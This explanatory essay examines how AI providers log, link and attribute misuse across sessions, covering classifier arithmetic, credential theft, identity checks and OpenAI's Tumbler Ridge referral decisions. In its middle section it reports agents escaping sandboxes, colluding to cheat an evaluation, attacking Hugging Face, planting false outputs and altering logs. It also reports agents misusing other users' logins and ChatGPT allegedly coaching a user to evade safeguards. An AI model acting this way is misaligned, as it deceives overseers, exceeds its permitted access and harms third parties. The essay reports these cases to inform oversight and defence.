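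They also tested whether the first alarm came in time to be useful, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Every monitor did badly on this measure when the user had split the goal into innocent-looking requests. On the same kind of attack, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 for identifying harmful conversations, but their first alarms were still poorly timed. An alarm raised after data has been stolen still helps an investigator, but it can't prevent the theft.

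More history does not necessarily improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared a model that judged one session at a time with the same model reading every incoming prompt in order, as one long log. Both lost roughly half their recall, the share of attacks they caught, when the evidence lay only in the combination of sessions. The paper proposes a small memory that ranks fragments and keeps the most informative ones. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hills and co-authors. In tests of coding agents, a longer history alone did not expose a hidden side task, but a monitor that tracked mounting suspicion did. If these findings hold up, a provider that stores everything may catch little more misuse than one that stores a well-chosen fraction.

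A monitor must also know which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (2026) tries to do this without tracing users, by comparing each request with the whole stream of earlier ones. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when nothing reliably linked the requests to one actor, the defences tested either failed or blocked too many ordinary users.

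### Three flags are sometimes no better than one

The strongest argument for linking sessions is arithmetical, illustrated here with assumed numbers rather than estimates for a real product. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, and one in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is planning serious harm. Suppose also that a classifier flags a session for 50% of the planners and 0.5% of everyone else.

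If the provider looks at one session per user, it flags 6,000 planners and about 6 million innocent people. No company could investigate that many people, and if the provider acted on the flags without investigating, 99.9% of the people it acted against would be innocent.

Linking sessions lets the provider require more than one flag. A planner is 100 times as likely as anyone else to set off the classifier (50% against 0.5%), so each flag multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 100, if the flags are independent. Those odds start at 1 to 100,000 and rise to 1 to 1,000 after one flag, 1 to 10 after two, and 10 to 1 after three. A provider that forgets each session can't combine flags from different sessions, so it never gets past 1 to 1,000.

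Even when everything works, a provider that looks at three sessions per user and requires a flag in all three finds 1,500 planners and misses 10,500.

The more serious problem is that repeated false alarms from the same user aren't independent. A novelist writing a thriller about a poisoner will set off the classifier in March and again in April because of the same book. The same goes for a security researcher who studies attacks. Brown and colleagues had their monitor treat security competition exercises as misuse, only to have realistic tasks to test it on. A student practising for a competition could set off a monitor like that every evening.

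Suppose all the false alarms come from the one innocent user in a hundred who does this kind of work. Each of these users' sessions has a 50% chance of being flagged, the same as a planner's. The classifier's overall false-alarm rate is still 0.5%, so a test on single sessions would not reveal that the false alarms are concentrated in this group.

| Sessions checked, all flagged | Planners found | Innocent people flagged, if false alarms are independent | Innocent people flagged, if they repeat for the same reason |
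|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,500,000 |

If false alarms repeat for the same users, the odds after three flags are 1 to 1,000, the same as after one. The second and third flags add no information, because a novelist is as likely to produce them as a poisoner. Requiring three flags therefore discards most of the planners and leaves a list made up mostly of people with unusual jobs. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A provider could find out where by measuring how often an innocent user with one flag gets another. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives this figure in the documents that make the case for looking across sessions.

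Evidence of a different kind helps identify misuse more than further flags of the same kind. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed experiments to make a virus more harmful. A vaccine researcher could have made that request. But the application also named a military institute as the site of the work, and investigators then found that the request had come through a service built to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. A virologist's vocabulary would explain the classifier's flag, but not the military institute or the use of that service. Even so, Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

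The honest engineer on the oil platform has the same problem as the novelist. If a classifier flags affectionate messages to a widow from a man who works offshore, it will flag his fortieth session for the same reason as his first. A complaint from Ruth's bank would help the provider distinguish Mark from the engineer in a way that forty more flags could not.

### When the agents themselves misbehave

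Records can also expose misconduct that no user asked for. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test in which they must exploit software flaws. Two staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

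They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote to themselves before acting. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board. One agent posted the first message on 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. About 700 later took part in the attack.

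Hugging Face could see part of this in its own logs, from which its forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Such logs show what an intruder touched, but they couldn't have shown that the attack was an offshoot of a much larger effort to cheat on a test. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the reason agents gave most often in their reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A written reason doesn't prove what drove a model's behaviour, but without the transcripts the investigators would mostly have been guessing.

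The links between transcripts mattered as much as their contents. The agent that started the board handed its work to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget and went on to direct a significant share of the cheating. Another agent found Hugging Face credentials and later devised a way to extract files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using that method. A single transcript would have given an investigator only one participant's view, but comparing the transcripts showed who had started what, and in which order.

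The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command outputs that an agent had planted, though the ones the investigators saw were crude tests and easy to spot. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful change to the originals. If the agents had been able to write to the only copy, investigators would have had to rely on the agents' honesty, which is a practical argument for the tamper-evident logs that the Singapore Consensus recommends.

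Outsiders still saw only what OpenAI gave them. The company supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps in an earlier set (METR, 2026). Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

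The episode is a strong reason to keep complete logs of agents under test. It is a much weaker reason to keep consumers' conversations, because these were a company's own agents working on its own tasks, and the transcripts contained no consumers' personal information. Logging also has limits, since whatever OpenAI recorded of the message boards in May and June did not prevent the attack in July.

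### How long should the window be?

Harmful projects vary too much in length for any one period to suit them all. In Anthropic's report, one customer of an illicit reseller drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The Russian drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but didn't begin the drone project until mid-May. Brown and colleagues measured how detection improved with the amount of related text, not the number of days, so their experiment doesn't show which period works best. Thirty days is a policy choice, and no published test shows it is better than ten or ninety.

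Longer windows catch slower projects, but they also give innocent people more time to collect flags. Under the same assumed numbers, with fully independent false alarms, if the provider keeps a hundred sessions per user, an innocent user has a 1.4% chance of collecting at least three flags. That is about 17 million people, compared with 12,000 planners, nearly all of whom would also reach three flags. The odds that a user with at least three flags is a planner are therefore about 1 to 1,400, compared with 10 to 1 when the three flags came from three sessions.

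A careful design would also count sessions without flags, or let old flags expire. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem during their two months of testing, when ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and increased false alarms. In response, they removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious items.

A window long enough for detection may still be too short for an investigation. Mark's courtship of Ruth takes three weeks, so a monitor with a 30-day window would still hold his first friendly message when the trading site appears. It would no longer hold that message if Ruth reported the theft months later. Keeping flagged chats longer, as Anthropic does, helps only if something flags them before they are deleted.

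### Could a score replace the conversation?

If the purpose is to add up suspicion across sessions, the provider could score each session, add the score to a running total and keep only the total, deleting the text. In a data breach or a court case, that total would reveal much less than a log.

The monitor built by Brown and colleagues uses scores to decide when a group of conversations deserves a closer look. A language model then reads stored excerpts and bases its decision on them, so the monitor needs stored text as well as scores.

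A bare score also doesn't show whether the flags are independent, which the arithmetic depends on. Three scores of 80 might come from three separate warning signs or from three sessions about the same novel, and nobody can tell which once the text is gone. The provider is then likely to treat the flags as independent without being able to check.

A short note keeps more of the reason for concern. OpenAI tested such notes, which it calls safety summaries, on simulated conversations in which the danger became clear only across several chats. With the summaries and related training, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the number of unsafe replies that remained is unknown. It also published no count of false alarms. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93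 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes.

These summaries only have to make ChatGPT answer more carefully, so a mistaken one may lead to an overcautious reply. If a provider used the same summary to close an account or call the police, a mistake would harm the user far more, and the user would want to see the words it was based on.

Summaries can be enough for research on misuse. Anthropic summarized each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse, using a description of the activity and a risk score from 0 to 100. It catalogued 13,873 actions and 482 techniques from the descriptions. But because the decisions to ban had already been made, this work provides little evidence about whether a summary would have been enough to make them.

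A note such as "asks about poisons for a thriller" would be much better for the novelist than a score of 80, but a poisoner could claim to be writing a thriller and get the same note. A reviewer who still had the conversations could check whether the user was really writing one.

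## Can a linked record show which person was responsible?

Suppose a reviewer has read all forty of Mark's sessions and is certain that they were part of a fraud. The police still have to find out whom to arrest. They must trace Ruth's loss to the session in which the agent helped, that session to an account, the account to a payment card or device, and the card or device to a person.

A mistake at any of the four steps can lead to the wrong person. If we assume that each step is right 90% of the time and that mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A company can therefore be very sure about the account and still be unsure about the person.

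### Following the chain back from Ruth

To connect the harm to a session, the police need something that appears in both Ruth's records and the provider's. An email works well, because her copy and the log have the same text, recipient and time. For the messages Mark pasted into another app, the police can compare only the wording, which he may have changed. If they have no account name, the provider can find that wording only by searching the conversations of people who have nothing to do with Ruth.

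The provider can usually link the session to an account easily, because it has to know which customer it is serving. But the log shows only that someone presented valid credentials for the account, and that person may have stolen them.

The next step, identifying the person, is harder because one person can have several accounts. For example, the person behind the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. A provider can look for accounts that share a card, a phone number, a device or a network address. This misses people who change all of these, and it can wrongly link different people. A family may share one card, and thousands of VPN customers may share a few network addresses.

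A record linked to the right device may still not show who was using it. Two workers in a scam compound could use the same laptop on alternate shifts, and the honest engineer's son could borrow his father's tablet. Writing style might help distinguish the users, but only in the prompts, because the agent wrote the messages that Ruth received.

A company might connect forty employees to one agent through a single API key, a string of characters that a program sends to identify the customer making a request. The provider then sees all forty as one customer. Only the company can work out which employee made each request, and only if its own software recorded it.

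### Stolen and resold access

Criminals run a busy trade in other people's access to AI models. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) describes a study of this trade by Okta, a company that sells login software. The most common method of getting access was to steal it from existing users, particularly with malware that copies session tokens and API keys from the victim's browser. A website gives the browser a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies a valid token can take over the session without logging in or passing a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

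Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which someone had published on Telegram. The data contained thousands of tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys. Okta's counts for Google, Microsoft and Amazon covered those companies' general login systems, so they don't show how many AI accounts thieves control.

A business may learn from its bill that its AI credentials were stolen. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The researchers' own report, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), mentions underground markets for these credentials. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power an automated hacking tool sold on criminal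 forums. The provider's log records all of this activity under the victim's account. A thief who used someone's flat-rate subscription to write a few affectionate messages a day would add nothing to the bill, so the owner might never notice.

When access is resold, the account may belong to neither the offender nor a victim. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers don't allow in China. The tenants take payment through WeChat or Alipay and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. The provider sees the reseller's account, and the reseller holds any record of the customer. Okta found a similar service called Poison Claude, which reportedly exploited credits for Amazon's cloud to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models.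 A badly configured connection let Okta's researchers observe nearly 900 active users.

Reselling also undermines the case for combining flags from several sessions. Three flags on a reseller's account may come from three unrelated customers, and one attacker's requests may be spread across several of the reseller's accounts. Closing an account may not help for long, because some sellers replace a banned customer's credentials for free, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report on research by Google.

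### When an agent logs in as someone else

An agent can act under the wrong person's name even if nobody has stolen anything. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies agents that serve several people from one shared memory. Such an agent may retrieve a note from its work for Alice while it is working for Bob. If the note contains Alice's password, the agent may log in as Alice and change her flight instead of Bob's.

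The researchers used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 99 invented users whose accounts an agent can enter and change. They measured separately whether another user's login reached the agent's prompt, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed.

The researchers put 763 past logins from all the users into one shared memory and retrieved five notes into the prompt for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included someone else's login. The agents seldom used these logins, though. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another.

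To find out when agents do use such logins, the researchers built a harder test. They started with a memory that held only the user's own logins and replaced one with somebody else's valid login, leaving the agent no other login for that app. Seven models attempted the same 35 tasks with each of several wordings, for 245 runs per wording.

| How the memory presented the other user's login | Runs in which the agent used it (of 245) | Runs in which it changed the other user's account |
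|---|---|---|
| As a record of "my previous sessions", with no owner | 209 | 75 |
| The same record, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 116 | 48 |
| The same, plus a warning that some sessions were for other users | 47 | 25 |
| As a note about an earlier session, with no owner | 60 | 31 |
| The same note, with the owner's name in the sentence | 1 | 1 |

The notes in the last two rows differ only in whether they include a name. One begins "Earlier session: logged into Gmail", and the other begins "Earlier session for Norman: logged into Gmail". Two of the models had also run both versions on an earlier set of 30 tasks, which brings the total to 305 pairs of runs. Agents used the wrong login in 92 of the 305 runs without the name and in one of the 305 runs with it.

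Four of the seven models accounted for 91 of those 92 runs. The other three hardly ever acted on a note of this kind, so a name could make little difference. The result held when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't simply matching the owner's name to a similar username. In the phone-number runs, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each used the wrong login in 17 of 35 runs without a name and in none with one.

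Weaker measures worked for only some models. The tag at the end of the line cut Grok 4.7's misuse from 28 runs to none, but cut Sonnet's only from 31 to 28. When the researchers instead told the agent to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person asking, Sonnet still misused it in 25 runs.

So and colleagues then tested false labels by marking every login as the requester's own. When the label was a sentence, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When it was an owner field at the start of the line, the figures were 32 and 30, about as bad as with no label. The agents could not tell a true label from a false one by reading it, and they rarely checked whose profile it was after entering the wrong account.

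The researchers designed this test to isolate the effect of wording, using one simulated environment and mostly templated notes, so it doesn't estimate how often deployed agents make the mistake. But it shows how a misleading trail can arise without anyone intending it. One user asked for earbuds, and DeepSeek paid for them with another person's saved card, even though a tag showed whose login it was using. The purchase passed all nine benchmark checks. A real shop's records would show a valid login to the cardholder's account, so an investigator would need the agent's own log to discover that someone else had asked for the earbuds.

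An ownership label is therefore only as reliable as the authentication behind it. So and colleagues recommend that the software take the owner's name from an authenticated session when it writes the note, and keep each user's memory separate. In their tests, only separate memories kept other people's logins out of the prompt entirely. But authentication has the weakness Okta found. If a thief has taken over Ruth's session, the software will correctly record the session as Ruth's, and the label will point to the wrong person.

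### Why a log is better evidence than memory

A memory system can also lose information about sources during consolidation, when it merges and rewrites its notes. Of two 2026 studies cited by So and colleagues, one found that consolidation can erase the authority of the original source, and the other found that it can turn unverified hearsay into confident statements. If Mark mentions a rumour that Ruth has sold her house, his assistant may end up storing the sale as a fact.

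Outside content makes the problem worse because its effect can be delayed, which Microsoft warns makes forensic work harder. If the hidden instructions in Microsoft's shared-document example reached the honest engineer's agent, the log for the day his schedule leaked would show only his own agent sending it. The log from several days earlier would show where the instructions came from, so in this case a record covering both days would protect the innocent user.

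A log can help him only if people can trust that nobody has changed it since it was written. One common technique for this is hash chaining. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. In a chained log, the system calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous fingerprint. The fingerprints in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

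| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 Session opens under Mark's account | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:16 User asks for a note about the trading site | 7c1 | e90 |
| 3 | 09:17 Agent emails the note to Ruth | e90 | 4ab |

If someone later changes "the trading site" in entry 2 to "the garden", the fingerprint of entry 2 will no longer be e90. The forger can calculate a new one, but entry 3 depends on the old one, so the forger must also recalculate the fingerprints of entry 3 and every later entry. The last fingerprint will then no longer be 4ab, and anyone who kept a copy of 4ab can see that the log has changed.

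The protection works only if the forger can't reach that copy. A provider that holds the only copy can rewrite entry 2, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain. It can also cut off the last few entries, because the shorter chain is still consistent. If the provider regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, it can no longer do either without risking discovery. The same arrangement would have exposed changes like those OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 to some of the activity logs they could reach.

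A perfect chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the system wrote them, or that the system recorded everything that happened. The chain also provides no evidence about who was using the keyboard. Entry 1 would look the same if a thief had opened the session with Mark's token.

A provider can delete conversations and keep a tamper-evident log intact if the log's chain contains a fingerprint of each conversation instead of its text. If Ruth later produces a saved email, an expert can check whether its fingerprint matches the one in the chain. However, someone could also guess a short message and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint. Adding random characters to the message before the calculation prevents this, but someone then has to keep those characters for as long as anyone may want to check.

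### What an identity check adds

A provider can ask for an identity document to connect an account to a legal name. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what the company requires before opening certain models and features. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number. An individual needs an original, physical government ID and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. People who fail the check keep the access they already had. For other accounts, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions only occasional requests, for example for a copy of an ID, so Mark could probably court Ruth for three weeks without receiving one.

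The checks are strictest for OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity access, which gives approved users fewer refusals. According to OpenAI, individuals must verify their identity and register a physical security key whose contents cannot be copied to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the process includes a know-your-customer check, like those banks carry out. Organisations may go through a separate process. For one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation's requests must also come from an approved network address.

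Anthropic asks for similar documents. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy due to take effect on 8 July 2026 covers an ID scan, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this lets a small group of users appeal when their accounts have been flagged but not banned. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may also see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or during "routine platform integrity checks".

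Verification gives an investigator a name to start from. It also makes it harder to open a new account after a ban, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. A physical key makes a login harder to share or sell, but it protects only the login itself. A thief who copies the session token afterwards may get past it unless the provider also ties the session to the device. Requiring an approved network address also helps against theft, because a stolen API key wouldn't work from elsewhere.

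An identity check can't establish who used the account on a given day. A reseller can pay someone else to pass the check. A scam syndicate could force a trafficked worker to hold up his own passport, and the record would then lead the police to one of the syndicate's victims.

The ID documents also create a new risk. Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic, holds the images. Anthropic can view them, and others can obtain them through valid legal process. Anthropic limits how long Persona may keep them, but the help page doesn't say what the limit is. When OpenAI introduced verification for developers, a user of its forum complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that biometric data could be auctioned if a partner went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. The user had no evidence that either was about to happen, but the harm would be hard to undo because people can't change their faces the way they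 can change a stolen password.

A passport check reduces honest users' privacy even if nobody steals the images. A woman who wants advice about leaving a violent husband may feel safer using an invented name, but the check would tie those conversations to her real one. Some credentials can prove that a person has passed a check without revealing their name, but none of the procedures described here uses them.

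### Do serious offenders simply go elsewhere?

All of these records exist only if the offender uses a service that creates them. An offender can instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on a private computer. No provider then sees the prompts, so there is no log to search or account to close. Critics of identity-linked records argue that determined offenders will do this or buy illicit access, so the records will mostly cover ordinary users.

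If 12,000 of 1.2 billion users were planning serious harm, as assumed in the earlier arithmetic on flags, the provider would hold the records of 100,000 people for every planner. If nine in ten planners left, it would hold the records of about a million people for every planner who remained, and everyone else would be just as exposed as before.

Recent evidence from Britain supports part of this argument. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against cyberattacks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", the two routes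 that critics of the records predict.

The NCSC's findings show that the alternatives are good enough to use, but not that record-keeping drove people to them. The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers used each route or how many used an ordinary account, and it doesn't say that anyone was trying to escape a provider's records. It emphasises low cost, and an attacker who wants to run an agent day and night has good reason to look for a cheap model whether or not anyone keeps logs.

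If an attacker uses an open-weight model, the provider can't detect the misuse, link the requests or attribute them to anyone. If the attacker uses resold access, the provider loses the customer's name but may still be able to stop the attack, because the requests pass through its systems, where a classifier can flag them and the provider can refuse them. A monitor that groups requests by similarity, like the one built by Brown and colleagues, could even link them without knowing who sent them.

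Defenders of records have two replies. The first is that many offenders are careless. The Moscow procurement manager had Claude write briefings that openly described a way around trade controls, and Anthropic has seen attempts at misuse in more than twenty countries. All of these people could have used open models instead. However, this evidence is biased because Anthropic can report only the users it noticed, so its count leaves out the careful ones.

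The other reply is that the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so anyone who needs one has to go through a provider. This is a good argument for checking the identity of people who want specialised cybersecurity models, as OpenAI does, but it is weaker for offences that don't need such a model. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the attacks it described. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, its technology chief, Whitehouse (2026), called the vulnerabilities that such tools find "low sophistication and well understood", so attackers don't need the strongest model to exploit them.

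The fraud workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues took some care to hide, but they still typed their scripts into a service that keeps records. They had little reason to switch to an open model they could run themselves, since the police catch hardly anyone in this trade. If records began to lead to arrests, more of them would have a reason to switch, and open models can already write warm messages to victims.

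## What happens after a provider flags a user as dangerous?

Unless the police already know to ask for a provider's records, the provider decides whether to share them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes this decision. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a comparable threshold for reporting violent users, so most of what outsiders know about referrals comes from OpenAI.

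### From flag to referral

Software first flags a conversation or an account. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known harmful files. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time, because software may flag a phrase without accounting for what the user meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for deeper investigation.

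If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Only a small number of cases go to the deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date.

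OpenAI's April 2026 account of these steps includes no formal warning before a ban. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company announced something similar in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this continues. A separate OpenAI policy (2026) covers emergencies in which the police contact the company first.

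| What OpenAI does | When it does so |
|---|---|
| Ends the chat | The user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| Pauses the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for that reason |
| Bans the account | OpenAI decides that the user broke its rules on violent activity |
| Alerts a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's | The teenager shows signs of acute distress, or OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence |
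| Tells the police on its own initiative | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Gives data to police who ask in an emergency | Someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and the data is necessary to prevent it |

OpenAI treats people who may harm themselves differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that in 2025, to respect their privacy, OpenAI did not automatically refer them to the police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced an alternative: adult users can choose a "trusted contact" in advance, and the company can notify that person if the user seems to need support.

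OpenAI wrote these rules to address violence. If a reviewer worked out what Mark was doing, the company could ban him, but a threat to Ruth's savings probably wouldn't meet the standard for calling the police. The published steps also don't include warning the intended victim.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Sixteen days after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister about how the company had handled the shooter's ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

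The press reported more detail about the decision. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two federal ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) recount that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month. Employees debated whether to refer the case to Canadian police, and the company's leaders decided that it did not meet their threshold.

The user opened another account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her.

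On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the first account. OpenAI published a description of its safety process a few days later, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge in it.

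Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence in a US federal court in California. The court has not yet decided whether the company was at fault.

The most serious claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter remain allegations. The US magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that the chatbot had advised her to present mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical to get past its safeguards. It also gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). In November, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made and later suggested improvements.

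*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) points out that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources for the September article. Mother Jones quoted unnamed people in the November one. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Canada's federal government thought the September article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. The journalist who wrote it was still waiting for the company's answers.

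### The fight over the chat logs

The logs could settle many of these questions, but OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026, and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports the arguments. The public normally has access to court records, so OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed this access.

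OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge said OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That left open whether the Act can ever apply to a chatbot, so a company could try again with a better argument. This matters to other users too, because the Act is one of the laws that might limit who else can obtain their conversations.

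OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law. The judge called this a "vague reference" and noted that no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month. Finally, the company argued that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, was still investigating the shooting. But the RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything, and the provincial government opposed sealing.

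Corley also thought it made little sense to seal everything when the press had already published so much. She granted the plaintiffs' request to withhold passages with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to propose how to withhold them. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She ordered the release of the remaining logs on 8 December.

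OpenAI was also resisting disclosure in Canada. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. The commissioner enforces the same privacy law that OpenAI was invoking in California.

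### Detection, linking or the decision to act?

Detection worked on the first account. OpenAI's software found it about eight months before the attack, and people at the company read the conversations.

OpenAI then decided not to tell the police. O'Leary later wrote that under its revised criteria, the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. But she wrote this after the attack, when the company already knew which account mattered. She didn't say how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, or how many of their owners never hurt anyone. It's also unclear what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack, when OpenAI's reviewers had seen no imminent plan.

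OpenAI also failed to link the new account to the one it had banned. Detection may have failed on the new account too. If the new conversations were as alarming as the old ones, a classifier could have flagged them without knowing who the user was. It is unclear from O'Leary's letter whether anything on the second account was ever flagged. If Mother Jones is right that the shooter learned to present her questions as fiction, that might explain any failure to flag them.

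Longer memory would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025. The reviewers already had the conversations and disagreed about what to do, and longer retention would not have changed the threshold. ChatGPT's memory wouldn't have helped with the second account either, because a new account normally starts with no memories.

A better link between the accounts might have made a difference. OpenAI found the second account once it had the shooter's name, which suggests that it already held something connecting the account to her, although it hasn't explained what. It might have caught her return by keeping the identifying details of people it bans for violence and checking new accounts against them. That would require far less data than a long history of every user's conversations, though it would still miss people who changed their details and wrongly flag some who shared a payment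 card with a banned user.

Even a successful match would not automatically have brought in the police. Under OpenAI's rules, the usual response to a returning user is another ban. But a user who talks about violence again after being banned for it gives reviewers new evidence, which they could have weighed alongside the old conversations. Whether this would have persuaded them to call the police is guesswork.

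The stored conversations became more useful after the attack because the families can use them to examine ChatGPT's responses as well as the shooter's messages. Without the logs, they would have to rely largely on OpenAI's description of its own product. The logs also contain a troubled teenager's private conversations, and much of that material was about to become public.

### More than 200 referrals

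OpenAI had begun revising its referral rules before the attack, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Its earlier standard was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The version published in April 2026 requires the risk to be credible but no longer specifies serious physical harm. This change and the more flexible criteria probably allow reviewers to refer more people.

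In her letter, O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds for raising a flag.

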